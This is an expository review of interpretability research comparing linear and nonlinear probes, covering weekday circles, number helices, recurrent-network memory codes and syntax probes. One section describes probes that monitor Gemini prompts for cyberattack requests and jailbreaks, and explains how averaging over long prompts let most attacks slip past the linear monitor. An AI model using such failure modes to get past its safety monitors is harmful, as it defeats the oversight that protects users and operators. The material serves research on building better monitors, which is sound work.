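In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the weekday circle by searching for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped similar SAE directions and scored the cloud of points that each group reconstructs. A cloud scored well if no rotation split it into two independent features or into two features that are never active together. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2-small, weekdays ranked 9th, years of the twentieth century 15th and months 28th. Mistral 7B also had circles of weekdays and months.

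GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is", so it represents the days of the week in a circle but can't do the arithmetic. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On 144 similar questions about months, Mistral answered 125 correctly and Llama answered 143.

To test whether Mistral and Llama use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the activation's top five principal components to the point (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the day's number. They then moved the activation to another day's point and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they moved Mistral's activations to points off the circle, the point's angle mostly determined the answer.

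The map that finds the circle is itself a linear probe. As with the idealised weekday circle, it fails only on labels that alternate around the circle, such as whether a month has 31 days. That label changes ten times in a year, so the best line through the plane classifies 8 of the 12 months correctly, compared with 7 for always predicting "yes".

Even this failure may not occur in real activations, which have thousands of dimensions. If the mean activations of the 12 months span 11 dimensions, as 12 points in general position do, a linear probe can split the means into any two groups. The probe fails in practice only if the differences outside the plane are too small relative to the other variation in the activations.

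### The space between the days

A linear probe could miss a feature encoded in the gaps between weekdays on the circle. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. If the model stored time of day as an angle in this way, a later hour would move each day's activation in a different direction. These directions cancel around the circle, so a linear probe trained on all seven days could not recover the time from the plane containing the circle.

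In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this with sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days. In Llama-3.1-8B, 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the weekday plane. Clock times shifted the activations within the plane by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

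The researchers then had the model predict when a train would leave. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An edit of the same size along a direction outside the plane, taken from the difference between "late" and "early", changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore used a separate direction for the time of day, and the small rotation was probably a side effect.

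Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at an early layer. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, which suggests that the model treats the circle as seven separate states. Seven linear detectors, one per day, may therefore describe the representation about as well as a continuous ring does. The evidence is limited because researchers do not fully understand why small edits have little effect in some regions of activation space, and because weekdays are already a discrete concept.

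Confidence is a better candidate for a missed feature. Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and varied how strongly the text favoured one day. As the two days became more equally likely, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle. At an even split, its average distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the text named one day with certainty. A linear probe confined to this plane and trained on all seven days would miss this distance, just as a linear probe missed country in BlueDot's network. However, the rest of the activation may well encode confidence linearly, because the sentences express it in words such as "usually".

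Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Feucht and colleagues, who found that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle to compute its answer.

### Helices for numbers

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B add two numbers below 100. They ran the numbers from 0 to 360 through GPT-J and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into repeating waves, to the activations after the first layer. The activations had strong components that repeated every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. For numbers up to 99, the largest principal component also increased roughly linearly with the number.

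To capture both patterns, they modelled the activation for a number a as

h(a) = C·(a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄))

with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C comes from a linear regression of the activations on these nine functions. With one period, the formula describes a helix, which circles around while moving steadily along an axis.

The researchers tested the fit by giving GPT-J an addition problem with one number changed, then replacing that number's activation with an activation for the original number. The table shows how much this raised the logit (the model's raw score) of the original answer, at the best layer for each method.

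| Replacement activation | Increase in logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| Fitted helix | 7.21 |
| Fitted circles without the straight-line term | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Fitted polynomial of degree nine | 3.09 |

Deleting the helix's dimensions harmed addition about as much as deleting the whole activation. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect, so the formula is not so flexible that it would fit any data. But the principal components did better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so the activation probably contains structure that the formula leaves out.

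The helix curves as a changes, but its formula is a sum of fixed directions, each scaled by one of the nine functions, so all nine are encoded linearly. A linear probe can read the number's size, its last digit and its tens digit. It can also distinguish odd from even, because cos(2πa/2) alternates between 1 and −1. It could hardly detect divisibility by three, since none of the nine functions repeats every three numbers.

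A linear probe should also miss the last digit of the sum for part of the computation. In GPT-J, attention heads in layers 9–14 copy the helices for both numbers to the end of the problem, and the feed-forward blocks of layers 14–18 combine them into a helix for the sum. Until then, the two helices determine the last digit of the sum, but reading it requires products, as in

cos(a + b) = cos(a)·cos(b) − sin(a)·sin(b)

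Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities like this one, but they could not isolate the step where it does so. A nonlinear probe that read the last digit early would be doing the addition itself, just as the second probe in Lee and Kondor's agreement task did its own computation.

### Magnitude codes in recurrent networks

*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* reports the clearest failure of linear methods in an ordinary trained network. The researchers trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a single activation as memory. The networks had to repeat sequences of up to nine symbols from an alphabet of 30. Networks of every size repeated at least 95% of the test sequences without a mistake.

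The researchers first assumed that the memory had a separate linear subspace for each position, and searched for these subspaces with a version of distributed alignment search. If the assumption was right, swapping a subspace between two inputs should change only the symbol at that position. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Both ideas failed in the smallest networks. In those networks, the gates that control how much of each new symbol enters the memory closed gradually and all together. This suggested that the network might add every symbol along the same set of directions and mark each symbol's position by how strongly it adds that symbol.

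To test this, they replaced a symbol by subtracting its vector and adding the new symbol's vector, both multiplied by a scale learned for that position. The table gives the share of edits that produced the predicted sequence.

| Entries in the memory | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
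| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

A simplified version of the GRU's memory shows how much a linear probe can detect. Let three symbols a, b and c each be +1 or −1, and let the memory be the single number 4a + 2b + c. Ranking the inputs by this number gives an AUC of 1 for a, 0.75 for b and 0.625 for c. The sign of the number gives a. Subtracting 4a leaves a number whose sign gives b, and then subtracting 2b leaves c. The GRU does the same when it repeats the sequence. It outputs the strongest symbol, receives that symbol as its next input and removes it from memory, which makes the next symbol the strongest.

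On the networks with 64 entries, neither a linear probe nor an ordinary nonlinear probe (a neural network) could decode the whole sequence at once. The probes that succeeded fed each decoded symbol back in before decoding the next. A researcher who compared only the two usual probes might have concluded that the information was absent.

The code suits a small network with this particular task. Giving each of 30 symbols its own direction at each of nine positions would take 270 directions, and the network has only 64 dimensions. Lack of space doesn't fully explain the code, because networks of the same size stored the positions linearly when they did not receive their own outputs as inputs. The code works only for reading a sequence in order or in reverse. The researchers suspect that transformers could learn a similar code but did not test this.

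The table also shows that a successful nonlinear edit doesn't rule out a linear code. In the bottom rows, editing by scale worked on the largest networks even though they had a linear subspace for every position. The researchers think the scales can imitate how those networks' gates close.

### Comparing linear and nonlinear probes directly

The strongest claim that linear probes generally miss signal concerns syntax. A structural probe learns a matrix B so that the squared distance |B(hᵢ − hⱼ)|² between two words' representations, hᵢ and hⱼ, matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's grammatical tree. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the inner products behind this distance with kernels. A radial basis function kernel significantly improved results in all six languages they tested, and they concluded that models encode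 at least part of syntax nonlinearly. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, simplified the design and also found that this kernel outperformed the linear version on BERT.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The two versions have the same number of parameters, which suggests that the kernel acts on the activations after B has transformed them. In that case the new squared distance is

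2 − 2·exp(−D/(2σ²))

where σ is a constant. This quantity increases whenever D does, so for the same B both probes rank all pairs of words identically and would build the same tree by linking the closest words. A better tree would have to come from a better B, perhaps because the new distance levels off and makes training less sensitive to words that are far apart. The gain would then reflect how the probe converts distance into tree steps, and the tree itself could still lie in a linear projection of the activations.

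At the other extreme, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found no advantage for nonlinear probes. They probed Llama-3.2-3B for the relation in sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and both kinds of probe were almost perfect. Since the sentence states the relation, a probe that only recognised the word "above" would do just as well, so the experiment cannot show whether a relation that the model has to infer would also be represented linearly. The model appears to use the directions they found, as steering along them changed its answer as intended in 74.3% of cases, though this ranged from 100% for "above" to 5% for "behind".

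*How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* includes such an inferred label. The models read a series of turns, such as "Turn to the left by 90 degrees". Linear probes recovered each turn's direction and angle with over 99% accuracy in most layers, but did poorly on the direction the viewer ends up facing. Neural network probes did better, though the paper gives no figures for the difference.

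The choice of label could explain this gap. After one turn of 90 or 270 degrees, the viewer faces right if the turn was 90 degrees to the right or 270 degrees to the left, and faces left otherwise. The final direction is an exclusive or of the turn's direction and size, both of which linear probes decode almost perfectly. A neural network probe could combine them even if the model never did, which is quite possible given how badly most of these models answered questions about the final view.

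The last two comparisons concern safety monitoring. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) extends a linear probe into a polynomial by adding higher-order terms. This is partly to match computation to the difficulty of the input, since a monitor can evaluate more of the polynomial's terms on difficult inputs, while a linear probe cannot use extra computation. The design would also suit measuring the probe gap. If training makes each truncated polynomial a good classifier on its own, the improvement from one degree to the next shows how much signal each degree adds.

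In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained each kind of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on validation data. Their overall score is an error rate that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary prompts.

The table collects the results of these comparisons.

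| Feature | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | Advantage of nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax, six languages | baseline | kernel | significant in all six |
| Stated spatial relation, layer 8 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Stated spatial relation, layer 16 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Stated spatial relation, layer 24 | 100% | 97% | −3 points |
| Final viewing direction | poor | better | positive |
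| Cyberattack requests, weighted error | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.65 points |

Earlier comparisons gave similarly small differences of 0.1 points for part of speech in ELMo and at most 0.032 in F1 for mistakes in mathematics. None of these tests showed the pattern seen in BlueDot's network, where a linear probe performed at chance and a nonlinear probe was nearly perfect.

### Curvature or a better way to combine tokens

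The linear and attention probes in the Gemini comparison differ in both how they score tokens and how they combine the scores. The linear probe scores each token with a weighted sum of its activation values, then averages the scores over the prompt. The attention probe scores each token by passing its activation through a small neural network, then combines the scores using learned weights that emphasise some tokens over others. Only the use of a neural network tests for curvature in activation space.

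Kramár and colleagues also changed how the linear probe combines tokens, keeping its trained weights but replacing the overall average with the highest value of a moving average. Their preferred probe makes both changes, applying the attention probe to windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result. The table gives error rates for the four versions.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | Missed jailbreaks | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
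|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 11.37% | 1.73% | 2.95% | 13.55% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 2.40% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% | 1.23% |

The linear probe missed almost every attack in a long prompt because averaging diluted the signal. An attack that takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes only about 0.1% of the average. With the same weights, the probe missed only 1.73% of these attacks when it used the highest moving average instead of the average over the whole prompt, so the signal was linearly readable at individual tokens. The attention probe missed 87.88%, even though it includes a neural network.

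Changing how the linear probe combined tokens, however, raised its false alarm rate on long ordinary prompts from 0.5% to 13.55%, because the highest of many scores is more likely to be high by chance. On harmless conversations about cybersecurity, the rate reached 75.41%. As a result, the linear probe's weighted error rose from 6.18% to 8.63%, compared with 2.64% for the preferred attention probe.

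That probe's token scores must separate attacks from harmless text more cleanly. Curvature could be part of the reason, but the learned weights could also account for it. To find out, a researcher would have to build a probe with the same windows and learned weights but a linear score for each token, then compare it with the neural network version. The results show that the way of combining tokens explains nearly all the missed attacks in long prompts, but without that test, they don't show what explains the remaining advantage.

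The same problem can affect probes for any feature of a whole text. A researcher who averages activations over tokens, or reads only the last one, may blame a low score on nonlinearity when the cause is the choice of tokens. Researchers can guard against this by using validation data to choose the token position, or by training the linear probe with learned attention weights over the tokens.

### What these studies leave out

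Researchers can only probe for features they have thought of and can label. These tend to be features that have names and that are often explicit in the text. Such features may be easier for a network to represent linearly than features it has to infer, or than intermediate quantities that nobody has named.

The choice of features to test can make linear structure look much more general than it is, as happened with word vectors. Lee and colleagues recount that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, reached 75% accuracy on an analogy test that adds and subtracts vectors, as in "king" − "man" + "woman". On a larger and more varied set of analogies, its accuracy fell below 30%.

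Researchers also tend to study layers where linear probes work. Tehenan and colleagues trained linear probes on every layer of their model, found high accuracy above the third layer, and chose layers 8, 16 and 24 based on that trend. This is reasonable for locating a representation, but it excludes the layers where a nonlinear probe might have done better. In BlueDot's network, the linear probe failed at one layer and worked almost perfectly at the layers on either side.

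Many papers don't test the linear assumption. Lee and colleagues note in their survey that a large share of the literature assumes linear representations to justify a method, such as an SAE or a steering vector. When a linear method fails, the researcher may drop the feature or report that no representation exists. For example, the survey cites a study of two language models in which Merullo and colleagues found linear representations of relations whose members often occur together in text, such as a country and its capital. They found none for rarer pairs, such as a company and its chief executive. The models may not have learned these facts, or they may store them in another form. A nonlinear probe could help distinguish these two cases.

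Other choices bias the evidence towards curved codes. Researchers are more likely to publish a circle in a language model than another direction, because the circle is more surprising. They also look where the shape is clearest. Engels and colleagues plotted the principal components that showed the circles best, and Gupta and colleagues took activations from natural text at the weekday word because the circular pattern was most pronounced there.

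Because of these biases, counting papers can't show how often linear probes miss signal. The survey's evidence summary has 12 entries for linear representations, five for circles, spirals and other nonlinear forms, and one for relations with no representation found. But these entries are published findings about features that researchers chose to study, and several cover many features at once.

### What an unbiased estimate would require

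The miss rate depends heavily on which population of features is sampled, so that population has to be fixed first. Suppose a network stores ten independent, balanced yes/no features along separate directions and nothing else. These features have 1,023 exclusive ors, counting each single feature as one. A linear probe can read the ten single features but does no better than a constant guess on the other 1,013. Sampling from all 1,023 would therefore give a miss rate of 99%, even though the network linearly stores everything it computes.

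SAE latents would bias the result in the opposite direction, because a linear probe can detect nearly all of them by construction. A better source would be a long list of properties that annotators wrote down before anyone probed the network. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders could add features people would not think of, though someone would have to label new texts for each one.

The researcher would then draw features, layers and token positions at random, and run equally well-tuned linear and nonlinear probes on each combination. They could count a miss when the linear probe's AUC is below 0.6 and the nonlinear probe's is above 0.9. Setting the thresholds in advance matters more than their exact values. For each apparent miss, the researcher would apply the earlier checks on the label and run an intervention.

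Estimating how often linear probes miss signal would take a large sample of features. If a study tested n independent features and found no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so showing that it is below 1% would take about 300 features. If the rate were around 5%, measuring it to within two percentage points would take about 460. Both numbers would be higher for related features, because probes tend to succeed or fail on them together.

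Even then, the count would include only the misses that the nonlinear probe could detect. It would have left out the magnitude code in the small GRUs, which the neural network probe also failed to detect. Researchers could estimate how many misses go uncounted by planting several kinds of known curved codes in the activations and measuring what share the nonlinear probe detects. If it detected 60% of them, and real curved codes were as easy to detect as planted ones, an observed miss rate of 3% would imply a true rate of about 5%.

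No one appears to have measured how often linear probes miss signal in trained networks. Engels and colleagues came closest, because they examined 1,000 groups of SAE directions without choosing the features in advance. But they looked for features that need at least two dimensions, and a linear probe can still read some of these, such as the weekday circle. They don't know why they found so few interpretable examples. Such features may be rary, or they may have more than two dimensions, escape the clustering method, or be among the high-scoring groups that nobody could interpret.
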